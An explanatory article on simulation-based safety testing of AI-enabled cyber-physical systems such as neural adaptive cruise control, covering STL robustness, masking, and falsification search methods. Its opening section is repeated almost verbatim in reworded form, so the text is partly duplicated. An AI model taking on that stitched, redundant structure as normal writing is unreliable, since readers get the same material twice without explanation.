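# Model-based safety analysis and repair of AI-enabled cyber-physical systems

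## What is an AI-enabled cyber-physical system, and how is one tested?

A cyber-physical system is a machine or an industrial process that software controls. The software repeatedly measures the physical part, computes a command and sends it. Cruise control, autopilots, pacemakers and the temperature control of chemical reactors all work this way. In an AI-enabled cyber-physical system, a learned component, usually a neural network, computes some or all of the commands. Engineers want to find out whether such a system can get into a dangerous state before it goes into service. They do much of this work in simulation, where a crash does no physical damage.

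### The feedback loop

Engineers call the physical part of the system, such as a car, the plant. Sensors measure its state, a controller turns the measurements into a command, and actuators such as brakes or valves carry the command out. In *When Cyber-Physical Systems Meet AI* (Song, Lyu and colleagues, 2022), the controller computes its command from the plant's state and an external input, and the plant then moves to a new state that depends on its current state and the command. The new state goes back to the controller, so a slightly wrong command also changes the situation in which the controller computes all later commands. An engineer therefore learns little about the whole system by checking commands one by one.

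Adaptive cruise control (ACC) is the standard example. It keeps a car, the ego car, at a speed chosen by the driver unless a slower car in front, the lead car, forces it to slow down. Most of the studies start from the ACC model published by MathWorks, which makes the modelling software Simulink. The external input is the lead car's acceleration, which the ego car cannot influence. According to the project page *Benchmarks*, the neural controller takes in the distance between the cars, their relative speed and the ego car's speed, and returns an acceleration for the ego car. The driver's chosen speed is 30 metres per second. The gap must never fall below 10 metres plus the distance the ego car covers in 1.4 seconds, which is 52 metres at 30 metres per second and 24 metres at 10 metres per second.

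How the car responds to a command is a matter of physics. *NNV* (2020), a paper about a verification tool of the same name, models each car with three equations:

x′ = v,  v′ = γ,  γ′ = −2γ + 2a − μv²

Here x is the position, v the speed, γ the actual acceleration, a the commanded acceleration and μ a small friction constant (0.0001). Friction aside, the third equation makes the actual acceleration approach the commanded one with a time constant of half a second. An ego car that was speeding up therefore keeps gaining speed briefly after the controller commands it to brake.

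The car moves continuously, but the controller works in steps. *Mosaic* (Xie, Song and colleagues, 2023) so adds two more devices to the loop: a sampler, which passes measurements to the controller at regular moments, and a data holder, which turns the controller's separate commands back into a continuous signal. At the 0.1-second control period that *NNV* uses, a 50-second drive involves 500 commands.

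### Where a neural controller comes from

Conventional controllers use a formula or model written by an engineer. A PID (proportional, integral, derivative) controller adds terms for the present error, the accumulated past error and the error's rate of change. Model predictive control (MPC) uses a model of the plant to predict its behavior over the next few moments and picks the command with the best predicted outcome. The original MathWorks ACC uses MPC with a linear model of how both cars move.

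One way to build a neural controller is to train it to imitate a conventional one. Engineers record many runs of the old system, pair each state with the command the old controller gave, and adjust the network's weights until its commands match the recorded ones. The networks can be small. For example, the ACC controllers in *AUTOREPAIR* (Lyu, Song and colleagues, 2023) have three hidden layers of only 10 or 30 neurons each. However, the training targets safety only indirectly, through agreement with the old controller. A network can match the old controller closely on average and still go wrong in situations that the recordings rarely contain, such as a lead car braking hard twice in a row.

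The other way is deep reinforcement learning (DRL). The network sends commands to the simulated plant and receives a numerical reward after each one, and training adjusts its weights to increase the total reward. For ACC, Song and colleagues wrote a reward function that penalises the controller when the gap is too small and otherwise rewards it for staying near the chosen speed. Because safety is one term in a sum, a controller may achieve a high total despite an occasional penalty. Algorithms for DRL include DDPG, TD3, SAC, PPO and A2C. Researchers label the resulting controllers with these abbreviations, so "ACC-TD3" is the cruise control whose network was trained with TD3.

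Engineers have some reason to use DRL controllers. In two of the nine systems that Song and colleagues compared, a water tank and a steam condenser, the PID controller overshot its target and briefly broke the safety limit, while the DRL controllers stayed within it. But in two others, a wind turbine and an automatic parking system, the DRL controllers did worse on safety than the conventional ones.

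### Why fault trees do not help much

Safety engineers have long used fault trees and failure-mode tables to analyse machines on paper. A fault tree starts from an accident, such as a collision, and works backwards through the combinations of component failures that could cause it. A failure-mode table starts from the components and lists how each can fail and what follows from each failure. Both methods require someone to be able to describe what each component does and what its failure looks like.

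In a neural controller, a single weight has no function of its own that could fail, and the network can issue a dangerous command even when every part works as built. Xie and colleagues argue that the older methods generally do not apply because the learned components are hard to explain, test samples are limited, and there is no comprehensive model of the system. I think that conclusion is a little too strong for the system as a whole.

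## What is an AI-enabled cyber-physical system, and how is one tested?

In a cyber-physical system, software controls a machine or an industrial process while it runs. The software repeatedly measures the physical part, computes a command and sends it. Examples include cruise control, autopilots, pacemakers and the temperature control of a chemical reactor. In an AI-enabled cyber-physical system, a learned component, usually a neural network, computes some or all of the commands. Before such a system goes into service, engineers want to find out whether it can get into a dangerous state. They do much of this work in simulation, where a crash does no physical damage.

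### The feedback loop

Engineers call the physical part of the system, such as a car, the plant. Sensors measure its state, a controller turns the measurements into a command, and actuators such as brakes or valves carry out the command. *When Cyber-Physical Systems Meet AI* (Song, Lyu et al., 2022) describes a controller that computes its command from the plant's state and an external input. The plant then moves to a new state that depends on its current state and the command, and the new state goes back to the controller. Because of this feedback loop, a slightly wrong command also changes the conditions under which the controller computes all later commands, so checking commands individually tells an engineer little about the whole system.

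Adaptive cruise control (ACC) is the standard example. It keeps a car (the ego car) at the speed the driver has chosen, unless a slower car in front (the lead car) forces it to slow down. MathWorks, which makes the modelling software Simulink, publishes an ACC model that many of the studies start from. The external input is the lead car's acceleration, which the ego car cannot influence. The project page *Benchmarks*, which documents several such systems, describes a version whose neural controller takes in three measurements (the distance between the cars, their relative speed and the ego car's own speed) and returns an acceleration for the ego car. The speed limit in this version is 30 metres per second. The gap must never fall below 10 metres plus the distance the ego car covers in 1.4 seconds, which makes 52 metres at full speed and 24 metres at 10 metres per second.

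How the car responds to a command is a matter of physics. *NNV* (2020), a paper about a verification tool of the same name, models each car with three equations:

x′ = v,  v′ = γ,  γ′ = −2γ + 2a − μv²

Here x is the position, v the speed, γ the actual acceleration, a the commanded acceleration, and μ a small friction constant (0.0001). Friction aside, the third equation makes the actual acceleration approach the commanded one with a time constant of half a second. An ego car that is speeding up therefore keeps accelerating briefly after the controller commands braking.

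The car moves continuously, but the controller works in steps. *Mosaic* (Xie, Song and colleagues, 2023) therefore adds two devices to the loop. A sampler passes measurements to the controller at regular moments, and a data holder turns the controller's separate commands back into a continuous signal. With *NNV*'s control period of 0.1 seconds, a 50-second drive involves 500 commands.

### Where a neural controller comes from

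Conventional controllers use a formula or a model written by an engineer. A PID (proportional-integral-derivative) controller adds three terms, based on the present error, the accumulated past error and the error's rate of change. Model predictive control (MPC) uses a model of the plant to predict its behavior over the next few moments and picks the command with the best predicted outcome. The original MathWorks ACC uses MPC with a linear model of how both cars move.

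One way to build a neural controller is to train a network to imitate a conventional controller. Engineers record many runs of the conventional controller, including each state and the command it gave, and adjust the network's weights until its commands match the recorded ones. The networks can be small. *AUTOREPAIR* (Lyu, Song and colleagues, 2023) used ACC controllers with three hidden layers of 10 or 30 neurons each. Training optimizes for agreement with the conventional controller, so it promotes safety only indirectly. A network can match that controller closely on average and still fail in situations that are rare in the recordings, such as when a lead car brakes hard twice in a row.

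The other way to train the network is deep reinforcement learning (DRL). The network tries commands on the simulated plant and receives a numerical reward after each one, and the training algorithm adjusts the network's weights to increase the total reward. For ACC, Song and colleagues wrote a reward function that penalises too small a gap and favours staying near the chosen speed. Because safety is only one term in the sum, a controller may have a high total reward despite an occasional penalty. DRL algorithms include DDPG, TD3, SAC, PPO and A2C. Researchers label controllers with these abbreviations, so "ACC-TD3" means the cruise controller trained with TD3.

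Engineers have some reason to use AI controllers. In two of the nine systems that Song and colleagues compared, a water tank and a steam condenser, the PID controller overshot its target and briefly broke the safety limit, while the DRL controllers stayed within it. In two others, a wind turbine and an automatic parking system, the DRL controllers did worse on safety than the conventional ones.

### Why fault trees fit badly

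Safety engineers have long had methods for analysing machines on paper. A fault tree starts from an accident, such as a collision, and works backwards through the combinations of component failures that could cause it. A failure-mode table starts from the components and lists the ways each one can fail and the effects of each failure. Both methods require someone to specify what each component does and what its failure looks like.

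Nobody can say this about the inside of a neural controller, because a single weight has no job of its own that could fail, and a network can produce a dangerous command when nothing in it has broken. Xie and colleagues argue that the older methods generally do not apply to AI-enabled systems, because the learned components are hard to explain, test samples are limited and no comprehensive model of the system exists. That seems right for the network but too strong for the rest of the system, since a radar or a brake line can still fail in ways that a fault tree captures.

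*An Empirical Study of Architectural Shift from Traditional to AI-Enabled Simulink Controllers* (Yusuf and Gaaloul, 2026) compares 31 conventional and 31 AI-enabled Simulink models. Blocks that enforce limits, such as a saturation block that caps the current in a motor controller, are largely absent from the AI-enabled models, although the 13 practitioners surveyed expected to see them. Their absence does not show that the learned controllers exceed their limits, since a network may have learned the limit in training, but an engineer can no longer trace that limit to a block in the diagram. The sample is also skewed toward DRL controllers, which make up 23 of the 31 AI-enabled models.

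### The benchmark systems

Companies keep most industrial models confidential, so researchers return to the same few public ones. Four of them matter most here.

| System | Input from outside | Output | Requirement in words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive cruise control (ACC) | Acceleration of the lead car | Speeds and positions of the cars | Keep a safe gap; in some versions, also stay below the set speed |
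| Abstract fuel control (AFC) | Pedal angle and engine speed | Deviation of the air-to-fuel ratio from its reference value | Keep the deviation small |
| Chemical reactor (CSTR) | Target concentration, which changes as the reactor moves to a higher conversion rate | Concentration of the reagent leaving the reactor | Stay close to the target towards the end of the run |
| Water tank | Reference water level | Actual water level | Be close to the reference level during certain windows of time |

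Toyota released the fuel control model. Its neural version computes a fuel command from the engine speed, the throttle angle, the air flow and the measured air-to-fuel ratio, which should stay near 14.7. The water tank's Simulink model has 919 blocks, compared with 297 for ACC, although the tank sounds like the simplest of the four systems. Water leaves the tank at a rate proportional to the square root of its height, so a controller that works well around one level may work less well around another.

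Studies that use the same benchmark can differ in how strict a requirement they set. For the fuel control, Song and colleagues allow a deviation of 0.2 in their hard safety requirement, Lyu and colleagues allow 0.15, and Xie and colleagues require less than 0.1. For the water tank, the permitted error is 0.2 in one study and 0.86 in another. Two papers on "AFC" or "the water tank" may therefore have set their controllers quite different tasks, and readers should check the requirements before comparing their percentages.

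### From a signal to a handful of numbers

A tester can treat the whole loop as one function. *Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems* (Arjomandbigdeli, Zhou and Bak, 2026) defines a simulator as a function M that takes an initial state and an input signal and returns an output signal. In ACC, the input signal is 50 seconds of the lead car's acceleration, and the output signal is the resulting motion. M includes both the network and the physics. The tester needs to see only what M takes in and returns, and can replay any run from its input. ARCH-COMP, a yearly competition for tools that test and verify such systems, relies on being able to replay runs. Participants submit the inputs they have found, and an organiser checks that each one breaks the requirement (Khandait, Arcaini and colleagues, 2026, *ARCH-COMP 2026 Category Report*).

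A signal has a value at every instant, and a search cannot vary infinitely many values. The search therefore usually chooses values only at a few evenly spaced moments, called control points, and a rule fills in the rest, either by holding each value until the next point or by drawing a straight line between points. For example, with five control points, a search can set the lead car's acceleration over 50 seconds by varying five numbers, each held for ten seconds. The list (0.5, 0, −1, 0, 0.5), in metres per second squared, describes a lead car that gains about 5 metres per second, cruises, brakes until it has lost about 10, cruises again, and returns to roughly its initial speed.

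Even with only five numbers per signal, there are too many combinations to simulate them all. If each number could take 21 values, there would be 21⁵ signals, or about 4.1 million. At 1.5 seconds per simulation, roughly the pace of several ACC experiments by Song and colleagues, running them all would take about 70 days. Search methods can therefore simulate only some of the signals, and some methods select them using an abstract model, a small finite model of the system that researchers build from recorded simulations.

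Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues consider a car with an automatic transmission that must not exceed a speed of 120 in the first 20 seconds. The test input consists of ten numbers, which set the throttle at seven control points and the brake at three. With full throttle at the first three points, none afterwards and no braking, the car peaks at 119.6 and narrowly passes. With full throttle at all seven points, it reaches 120.2 and fails. The third throttle point is at about 16.7 seconds and the fourth at 25, so in the first run the throttle is falling during the last three seconds of the test period, which is enough to keep the car below 120.

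Five ten-second segments cannot represent a driver who brakes sharply for two seconds, so a search over such segments will never find an accident that requires such braking. ARCH-COMP deals with this by having two settings. In one, the participants choose their own control points within reason. In the other, the organisers fix them, with ten segments over 50 seconds for the throttle in fuel control and five over ten seconds for a pacemaker. In either setting, a search that finds nothing has covered at most the signals that its control points can express.

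### Testing, falsification and verification

Ordinary testing means running the system on chosen or random inputs and checking each run. The results apply to those runs and, if the inputs were random, provide an estimate for other runs drawn the same way. The safety rate is the share of sampled runs that satisfy the safety requirement. Lyu and colleagues sampled 10,000 runs for each of two ACC controllers and found 9,682 safe runs for the first and 8,200 for the second. The safety rate depends on the mix of inputs and would probably have been lower if the sample had included more hard braking.

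Falsification is a search for an input that makes the system violate a requirement. Researchers write the requirement in signal temporal logic (STL), a formal language for signals that change over time. They then give each run a robustness value, the margin by which it satisfied or violated the formula. The search uses the values from earlier runs to choose the next input. A counterexample proves that the simulated system can violate the requirement, but failing to find one doesn't prove that the system always satisfies it.

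Because most of these searches involve chance, researchers repeat them and measure the success rate, which is the share of runs in which a method finds a counterexample within its budget. Song and colleagues ran each method 30 times, with at most 300 simulations per run. On ACC-TD3, one method succeeded in 25 runs and another in 16, while the remaining two failed in all 30. Someone who had used only those last two methods would have found no counterexample in 60 runs, even though the controller was unsafe. A low success rate therefore doesn't show that a controller is safe.

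Verification aims to prove that the requirement holds for every case in a stated set, which is a much stronger conclusion and much harder to reach. Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the complexity of the systems, the ad hoc way engineers build them, and the fact that many practical cases are undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can solve the problem in general. The stated set also tends to be narrow. *NNV* checks whether the ego car keeps its distance in the five seconds after the lead car starts to brake. *Closing the Loop* (2026), a recent paper on verifying neural feedback systems, still fixes the lead car's commanded deceleration at 2 metres per second squared. By contrast, a falsification tool can let the lead car speed up and brake over 50 seconds in any pattern the control points allow.

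Even a proof holds only for the plant model it uses. *NNV* trained its ACC network on a linear model of the cars. For one range of starting conditions, the tool returned "safe" for this network with the linear model and "unsafe" with a nonlinear one. A real car differs from both models, and the difference between a simulated execution and the real one, called the reality gap, limits what a proof or a counterexample can show about how the car will behave on the road.

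## How is "unsafe" turned into a number?

The robustness of a simulated run is a number that shows whether the run broke the requirement and how close it came. It is calculated by applying a set of rules to the run and the requirement's formula in signal temporal logic (STL).

### Writing a requirement in STL

The smallest STL formula is a comparison that is true or false at each moment, such as "the gap minus 10 metres is greater than zero". Ernst, Hasuo and colleagues (2018), in *Time-Staging Enhancement of Hybrid System Falsification*, write comparisons as f(x) > 0, where f is any function that turns the values of the signals at one moment into a number. Engineers build longer formulas out of shorter ones:

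φ ::= f(x) > 0 | ⊥ | ¬φ | φ₁ ∧ φ₂ | □[a,b] φ | ◇[a,b] φ | φ₁ U[a,b] φ₂

⊥ stands for "false", ¬ for "not" and ∧ for "and". The last three forms refer to time. "Always" (□) requires φ throughout the interval from a to b, and "eventually" (◇) requires it at least once in that interval. "Until" (U) requires φ₂ to be true at some moment in the interval and φ₁ to hold up to that moment. For example, □[0,50](gap > 10) means the gap must stay above 10 metres for the first 50 seconds. "Or" (∨) and "if … then" (→) are abbreviations, with A → B meaning ¬A ∨ B.

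Each form has its own rule for computing robustness. In the table below, ρ(φ, t) is the robustness of φ at time t, and the robustness of a whole run is ρ(φ, 0).

| Formula | Robustness at time t |
|---|---|
| f(x) > 0 | f(x(t)), the margin at that moment |
| ¬φ | −ρ(φ, t) |
| φ₁ ∧ φ₂ | The smaller of ρ(φ₁, t) and ρ(φ₂, t) |
| φ₁ ∨ φ₂ | The larger of ρ(φ₁, t) and ρ(φ₂, t) |
| □[a,b] φ | The infimum of ρ(φ, t′) for t′ between t + a and t + b |
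| ◇[a,b] φ | The supremum of ρ(φ, t′) for t′ between t + a and t + b |
| φ₁ U[a,b] φ₂ | The supremum, over t′ between t + a and t + b, of the smaller of ρ(φ₂, t′) and the infimum of ρ(φ₁, t″) for t″ from t up to t′ |

The formula ⊥ has robustness −∞. An infimum is the lowest value in a set, or the limit the values approach from above if there is no lowest one. A supremum is the equivalent at the upper end. For a run stored as a finite list of samples, they are the minimum and the maximum.

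Suppose the ACC must always keep a gap of more than 10 metres, and the gaps sampled in a short run are 20, 12, 9 and 14 metres. Subtracting 10 from each gives margins of 10, 2, −1 and 4. The robustness of an "always" requirement is the lowest margin, here −1, so the run violates the requirement by one metre. A dip between two samples would not affect the result, so the sampling has to be fine enough to catch any dip that matters.

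Suppose a car must keep braking until the gap exceeds 10 metres. At three successive samples, it brakes at 3, 2 and 1 metres per second squared while the gap is 6, 9 and 12 metres, so the gap margins are −4, −1 and 2. The rule for "until" scores each sample by the smaller of its gap margin and the weakest braking before it. The first two samples score −4 and −1. The third scores 2, because its gap margin and the weakest earlier braking are both 2. The supremum of these scores is 2, which is positive, so the run satisfies the requirement.

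### What the sign and the size mean

A run satisfies the formula if its robustness is positive and violates it if its robustness is negative. This is true of a single comparison by definition, and the rules preserve it for longer formulas. For example, the robustness of an "and" formula is the smaller of its two parts' robustness values, so it is positive only if both are positive. A robustness of zero doesn't determine whether the run satisfies the formula. If the gap is exactly 10 metres, "gap > 10" is false and its negation is true, but both have robustness zero.

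The size of the robustness value makes a guided search possible. *Multi-Armed Bandits for Boolean Connectives in Hybrid System Falsification* (Zhang, Hasuo and Arcaini, 2019) compares three runs of a car that must stay below a speed of 120 for 30 seconds. The top speeds are 90, 110 and 130, so the robustness values are 30, 10 and −10. A true-or-false check gives the same result for the first two runs, although the second came much closer to the limit. With robustness, a search algorithm can favor inputs like those of the second run and keep changing them in whatever direction lowers the value, until it falls below zero.

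However, the size of the score is a poor measure of danger because it depends only on the worst moment. A gap that is one metre too small for a tenth of a second scores the same as one that is one metre too small for ten seconds. Zhang and colleagues note that other definitions account for time, for example by measuring how long before a deadline a required event occurs, but they use the standard definition for simplicity.

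### When one quantity hides another

Robustness takes its unit from the requirement, such as metres for distance or metres per second for speed, so a formula that combines the two compares numbers in different units. Suppose the ACC must keep its gap and also stay below 30 metres per second. In one run, the smallest distance margin is 5 metres and the smallest speed margin is 0.5 metres per second. The robustness of the conjunction is the smaller number, 0.5. If another input reduces the distance margin to 1 metre and leaves the top speed unchanged, the robustness is still 0.5, even though the car came four metres closer to a violation. A search algorithm guided only by robustness therefore gets no signal to continue in that direction.

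If speed is measured in kilometres per hour instead, the speed margin is 1.8, so the robustness falls from 1.8 to 1 when the distance margin falls from 5 to 1. The two runs and the meaning of the requirement are the same, but the search can now make progress on the distance. Researchers call this the scale problem, and say that a quantity masks a second one when the second has no effect on the result.

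In an "or", the larger number does the masking. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a car whose speed must be above 20 whenever its engine turns faster than 4,000 revolutions per minute (rpm). As an abbreviation of "or", this becomes

□[0,30](¬(rpm > 4000) ∨ (speed > 20))

and at each moment the robustness is the larger of 4000 − rpm and speed − 20. At 3,000 rpm and a speed of 40, the two numbers are 1,000 and 20, so the speed does not count. Measuring the engine in revolutions per hour would raise the constant to 240,000 and make the masking worse. The example matters because, as Zhang and colleagues note, many industrial requirements have this form, in which a trigger must always lead to a countermeasure.

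Even a requirement about a single quantity can leave the search without a direction. In *On Optimization-Based Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems*, Ramezani (2022) tested an ACC against the requirement that the gap to the lead car always exceed a safe distance. The thesis mapped robustness for 400 combinations of the lead car's acceleration during the first 7.5 seconds, between 0 and 3, and its acceleration for the rest of a 30-second run, between −3 and 0. Robustness was the same for every combination in which the lead car accelerated hard and then braked only lightly. The lead car was pulling away from an ego car that could not exceed 30 metres per second, so the smallest margin occurred at time 0, before the input had any effect. If a search starts in this flat region, small changes to the input don't change the robustness, so they give no indication of where on the map the counterexamples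 lie.

### Rescaling and other scores

An experiment by Zhang and colleagues suggests that rescaling the signals to similar magnitudes, the obvious remedy for the scale problem, can backfire. Their test case was a car with an automatic transmission, which had to keep its speed below a limit between 133 and 137 and its engine below 4,780 rpm. They multiplied the speed signal and the speed limit by the same factor, which leaves the meaning of the requirement unchanged, and ran a standard falsification tool, Breach, 30 times for each of five speed limits. The last column shows their own method, which the next subsection explains.

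| Factor applied to speed | Breach: average successes out of 30 | Bandit method: average successes out of 30 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 29.6 | 29.4 |
| 1 | 11.2 | 28.0 |
| 10 | 0.4 | 27.6 |
| 1,000 | 0.2 | 28.0 |

Someone who wanted comparable magnitudes would choose a factor of roughly 10, which puts both limits in the thousands, but Breach almost always fails with that factor. It does best when the factor makes the speed tiny compared with the engine's rpm, probably because the speed limit is easier to break. With a factor of 0.01, the speed margin is nearly always the smaller number, so the search works on the speed alone. With larger factors, the engine's margin is often smaller, and the search uses up its attempts on a limit it can hardly break. To pick the right factor, an engineer would have to know in advance which part of the requirement the system can violate, which is what the test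 is supposed to find out.

Another remedy is to replace the minimum with a formula that depends on both margins. Ramezani describes an additive semantics that combines two positive margins s and z into

1 / (1/s + 1/z)

which is also the formula for two electrical resistors in parallel. If only one part of the conjunction fails, the result is the size of that violation, and if both fail, the two violations add up. In the ACC example, margins of 5 and 0.5 give 0.45, and margins of 1 and 0.5 give 0.33, so the change in distance now affects the score. "Always" combines the margins at all moments in the same way, with a correction for the length of the time step. Two runs with the same worst moment can therefore receive different scores, which helps in flat regions.

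The additive formula reduces masking but does not remove it. With margins of 1,000 for the engine and 10 for the speed, the score is 9.90, and halving the engine's margin lowers the score only to 9.80. Zhang and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about an older proposal that uses addition for "or" and multiplication for "and". They doubt that any fixed set of operators would avoid the scale problem.

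Ramezani's map of the ACC supports a similar caution about flat regions. MARV (mean alternative robustness value), a score that depends on all the values of a satisfied signal, varied where the standard robustness was flat. But in another region, where the lead car accelerated only gently at first, MARV's slope did not point towards the violations. The additive score varied in both regions, though only very slightly. Ramezani concludes that no single score always guides the search to a violation and proposes using several in the same search. The map covers only two input numbers and one requirement, but that is enough to show that both the standard score and MARV can fail to guide the search.

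### Scoring one part at a time

Zhang and colleagues avoid the comparison between units altogether. Their method treats the two parts of a requirement as two slot machines with unknown payouts, a standard problem in statistics known as the multi-armed bandit. In each round, the algorithm picks one part, say the speed limit, and searches for an input that lowers the margin of that part alone. It then computes a reward for that part,

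(highest margin so far − latest margin) / highest margin so far

The reward has no unit because its numerator and denominator have the same unit, so the algorithm can compare rewards for speed and rpm fairly. It usually picks the part with the higher reward but occasionally returns to the other in case that part's early results were low by chance.

This is enough for a conjunction, because breaking either part breaks the whole requirement. For an "or", both parts have to fail at the same moment, so the algorithm measures the margin of the chosen part only at moments when the other part fails. A negative result then proves that the whole requirement fails. This works when each part is easy to break individually but breaking both at once is hard. If the other part never fails, there are no moments to measure.

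As the table above shows, changing the units hardly affected the bandit method. It also did better than Breach on requirements that had not been rescaled. Over eight versions of the speed-and-engine requirement, with speed limits from 130 to 137, Breach averaged 14.1 successes and the bandit method averaged 28.2. For a fuel control requirement, the average rose only from 14.4 to 16.4. One of the three test systems had a neural controller, which had to hold a magnet at a set height above an electromagnet. The averages for its two requirements rose from 20.8 to 22.6 and from 27.2 to 30. These smaller gains suggest that the scale problem was not always the main obstacle.

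The bandit method handles only two parts joined by a single "and" or "or" inside an "always". QB-robustness, which combines quantitative and Boolean (true-or-false) evaluation, extends the idea to nested formulas. Ramezani lists it as the basis of ForeSee, a tool that runs on top of Breach. The requirement forms a tree, with the whole formula at the top and the single comparisons at the bottom. The algorithm picks a path from the top to one comparison and calculates a numerical margin only along that path. It checks every other part just for truth or falsity:

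- In an "and", if the other parts are true, the score is the margin of the chosen part. If any of them is false, the whole conjunction is false and the score is −∞.
- In an "or", if the other parts are false, the score is again the margin of the chosen part. If any of them is true, the whole disjunction is true and the score is +∞.

The sign of the score is still correct whichever path the algorithm picks, but some paths guide the search much better than others. For example, a car with five gears might be required to stay below gear 6 and below a speed of 130. The car cannot break the gear limit, but the gear margin is only a few units, so it masks the speed margin until the car is almost at the speed limit. A path that leads to the speed comparison avoids this masking. ForeSee looks for good paths with Monte Carlo tree search. It runs short searches along individual paths, rates each path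 by the relative drop in the score, and spends more of the remaining time on higher-rated paths while still trying the others occasionally.

ForeSee's developers compared it with Breach on 30 requirements for three simulated systems, with 30 runs each and a limit of 15 minutes per run. ForeSee succeeded more often on 25 requirements and Breach on four. On a variant of the gear example, Breach succeeded in at most two runs and ForeSee in at least 29. Breach was clearly better on one requirement whose parts were all hard to break and had to fail together. No path was better than the rest, so ForeSee wasted time comparing them. None of the three systems had a neural controller, but masking comes from the formula and the units of the signals, so it should affect neural controllers in the same way.

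### How the choice of requirement decides the result

Better scores help a search find violations of the stated requirement, but not hazards that the requirement leaves out. An ACC that never starts moving satisfies every rule about keeping its distance from a car that drives away. One that brakes violently every few seconds may satisfy them too, although it could endanger the car behind. Xie and colleagues address the first problem by measuring performance separately, as the share of time steps in which the ego car's speed is within 0.2 of the target. The second is harder to express as a requirement. Ramezani notes that standard STL cannot adequately distinguish some kinds of oscillation, so researchers have proposed extensions to it.

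Small changes to a threshold can greatly change how often a search tool finds a counterexample. Zhang and colleagues varied the constants in their requirements to obtain tests of graded difficulty, keeping the engine model and search tool the same. For fuel control in its normal mode, Breach found a counterexample in all 30 runs when the permitted deviation from the reference air-to-fuel ratio was 0.16, in 16 runs when it was 0.17 and in 11 when it was 0.18. In the mode that supplies extra fuel for power, the number of successful runs fell from 30 to 2 across five limits between 0.222 and 0.23. A success rate therefore depends on the threshold as well as the system, and an experimenter who can choose the threshold freely can make the same controller look more or less robust.

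The form of the requirement also matters. Xie and colleagues search for violations of two ACC requirements. The strict one is the familiar safe-gap rule, which requires a gap of at least a fixed distance plus 1.4 times the ego car's speed. The other allows the gap to become too small if it recovers within five seconds. Let m(t) be the distance margin at time t. The "if" part of the recovery requirement applies when m(t) is negative, so the rules for "if … then" and "eventually" give the larger of m(t) and the highest margin in the next five seconds. Because those five seconds include t, this is simply the highest margin in the window. The robustness of the run is the lowest such value over all windows. A run therefore violates the recovery requirement only if the gap stays too small for a full five seconds.

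In an example run, the ego car drives at a constant 30 metres per second. The gap is 60 metres except for three seconds in the middle, when it is 45. Under the strict requirement, with a fixed distance of 10 metres, the gap must be at least 52 metres. The table also includes the looser rule that Xie and colleagues use to score a runtime monitor, and the fixed distance from an example by Lyu and colleagues.

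| Requirement | Source | Robustness of the run |
|---|---|---|
| Gap always at least 10 + 1.4v | Xie and colleagues | −7 |
| Gap back above 10 + 1.4v within five seconds | Xie and colleagues | 8 |
| Gap always at least 10 | Xie and colleagues | 35 |
| Gap always above 5 | Lyu and colleagues | 40 |

The same drive violates one rule and comfortably passes the other three. The recovery requirement makes some sense when another driver has just cut in, since no controller can restore a 52-metre gap instantly, but it sets no lower limit on the gap in the meantime. If the plant model ignores the physics of a collision, a simulated run in which the cars touch and separate again within five seconds satisfies the requirement. An engineer who wants to allow for cut-ins therefore needs a second requirement that rules out contact, and joining the two with "and" again raises the question of which margin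 the search will follow.

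## How does a search find violations, and why does it fail on some neural controllers?

Falsification tools all run much the same loop. The tool proposes an input, simulates the system with it, computes the robustness of the run and uses the result to propose another input. If the robustness is negative, the tool stops and returns the input as a counterexample. If the tool uses up its budget, say 300 simulations, it reports that it found no counterexample.

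When testing an ACC, the search might use five numbers as input, each setting the lead car's acceleration for one time segment. Suppose the robustness is 20 metres when the lead car keeps a constant speed. The tool then makes the lead car brake in the fourth segment, which lowers the robustness to 12 metres. Harder braking lowers it to 3. When the lead car also speeds up before braking, the robustness drops to −1, which is a violation, so the search stops.

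### How the algorithms choose the next input

Uniform random sampling ignores all earlier results. If a share p of the possible inputs violates the requirement, N random simulations find at least one violation with probability

1 − (1 − p)^N

With 300 random simulations, the chance of finding at least one violation is about 95% if one input in 100 causes a violation, but only 26% if one in 1,000 does. Guided algorithms are designed to improve the chance of finding rare violations.

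Hill climbing changes the current input slightly and keeps the change if the robustness falls. (The name comes from problems where the goal is a higher value, but here the goal is a lower one.) The search can get stuck in a local minimum, an input that satisfies the requirement but has lower robustness than all its neighbours. Song and colleagues use the term more broadly, for any algorithm that samples some inputs at random, computes their robustness and then samples where lower values seem likely.

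Nelder-Mead, one member of that family, keeps a set of inputs with one more input than there are numbers to choose, such as six inputs for five numbers. It repeatedly replaces the worst input with one on the opposite side of the others, and shrinks the set when that doesn't help. Global Nelder-Mead (GNM) does this from several starting points, so that one local minimum doesn't end the search.

Simulated annealing escapes local minima by sometimes accepting a worse input. If a change raises the robustness by Δ, the algorithm accepts it with probability e^(−Δ/T), where T is a "temperature" that falls during the search. For a rise of 2, the probability is 61% at a temperature of 4 and about 2% at a temperature of 0.5. The algorithm therefore moves freely at first and behaves increasingly like plain hill climbing as the temperature falls.

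CMA-ES (covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy) draws a batch of inputs from a bell curve with one dimension for each number in the input. It moves the centre of the curve towards the inputs with the lowest robustness and stretches the curve in the directions those inputs vary. If these inputs tend to combine strong acceleration in one segment with hard braking in the next, later batches will contain more such combinations.

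Bayesian optimisation fits a statistical model, usually a Gaussian process, to the robustness values from all simulations so far. For any untried input, the model gives a predicted robustness and an uncertainty. One common rule is to try the input with the lowest value of the prediction minus twice the uncertainty. Between inputs with predictions of 3 ± 1 and 5 ± 3, this rule selects the second, because 5 − 6 is lower than 3 − 2. The method works well with few simulations when similar inputs have similar robustness. Elimelech, Lahijanian and colleagues (2024), in *Falsification of Autonomous Systems in Rich Environments*, warn that performance can drop sharply for composite requirements, for which similar inputs may not have similar robustness.

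ForeSee applies Monte Carlo tree search to the parts of a formula, but the same method can also build the input piece by piece. Each level of the tree stands for a time segment and each branch for a range of values in that segment. Five segments with three ranges each give 243 complete paths. The search favours the branches that have done best so far. In *Two-Layered Falsification of Hybrid Systems Guided by Monte Carlo Tree Search* (Zhang, Ernst and colleagues, 2018), the tree search picks the ranges, and hill climbing then looks for the best values within them. *Fast Falsification of Hybrid Systems* (2018) describes a different tree search that adapts to how complex each segment of the input has to be, so it can use short segments where a violation requires a quick change.

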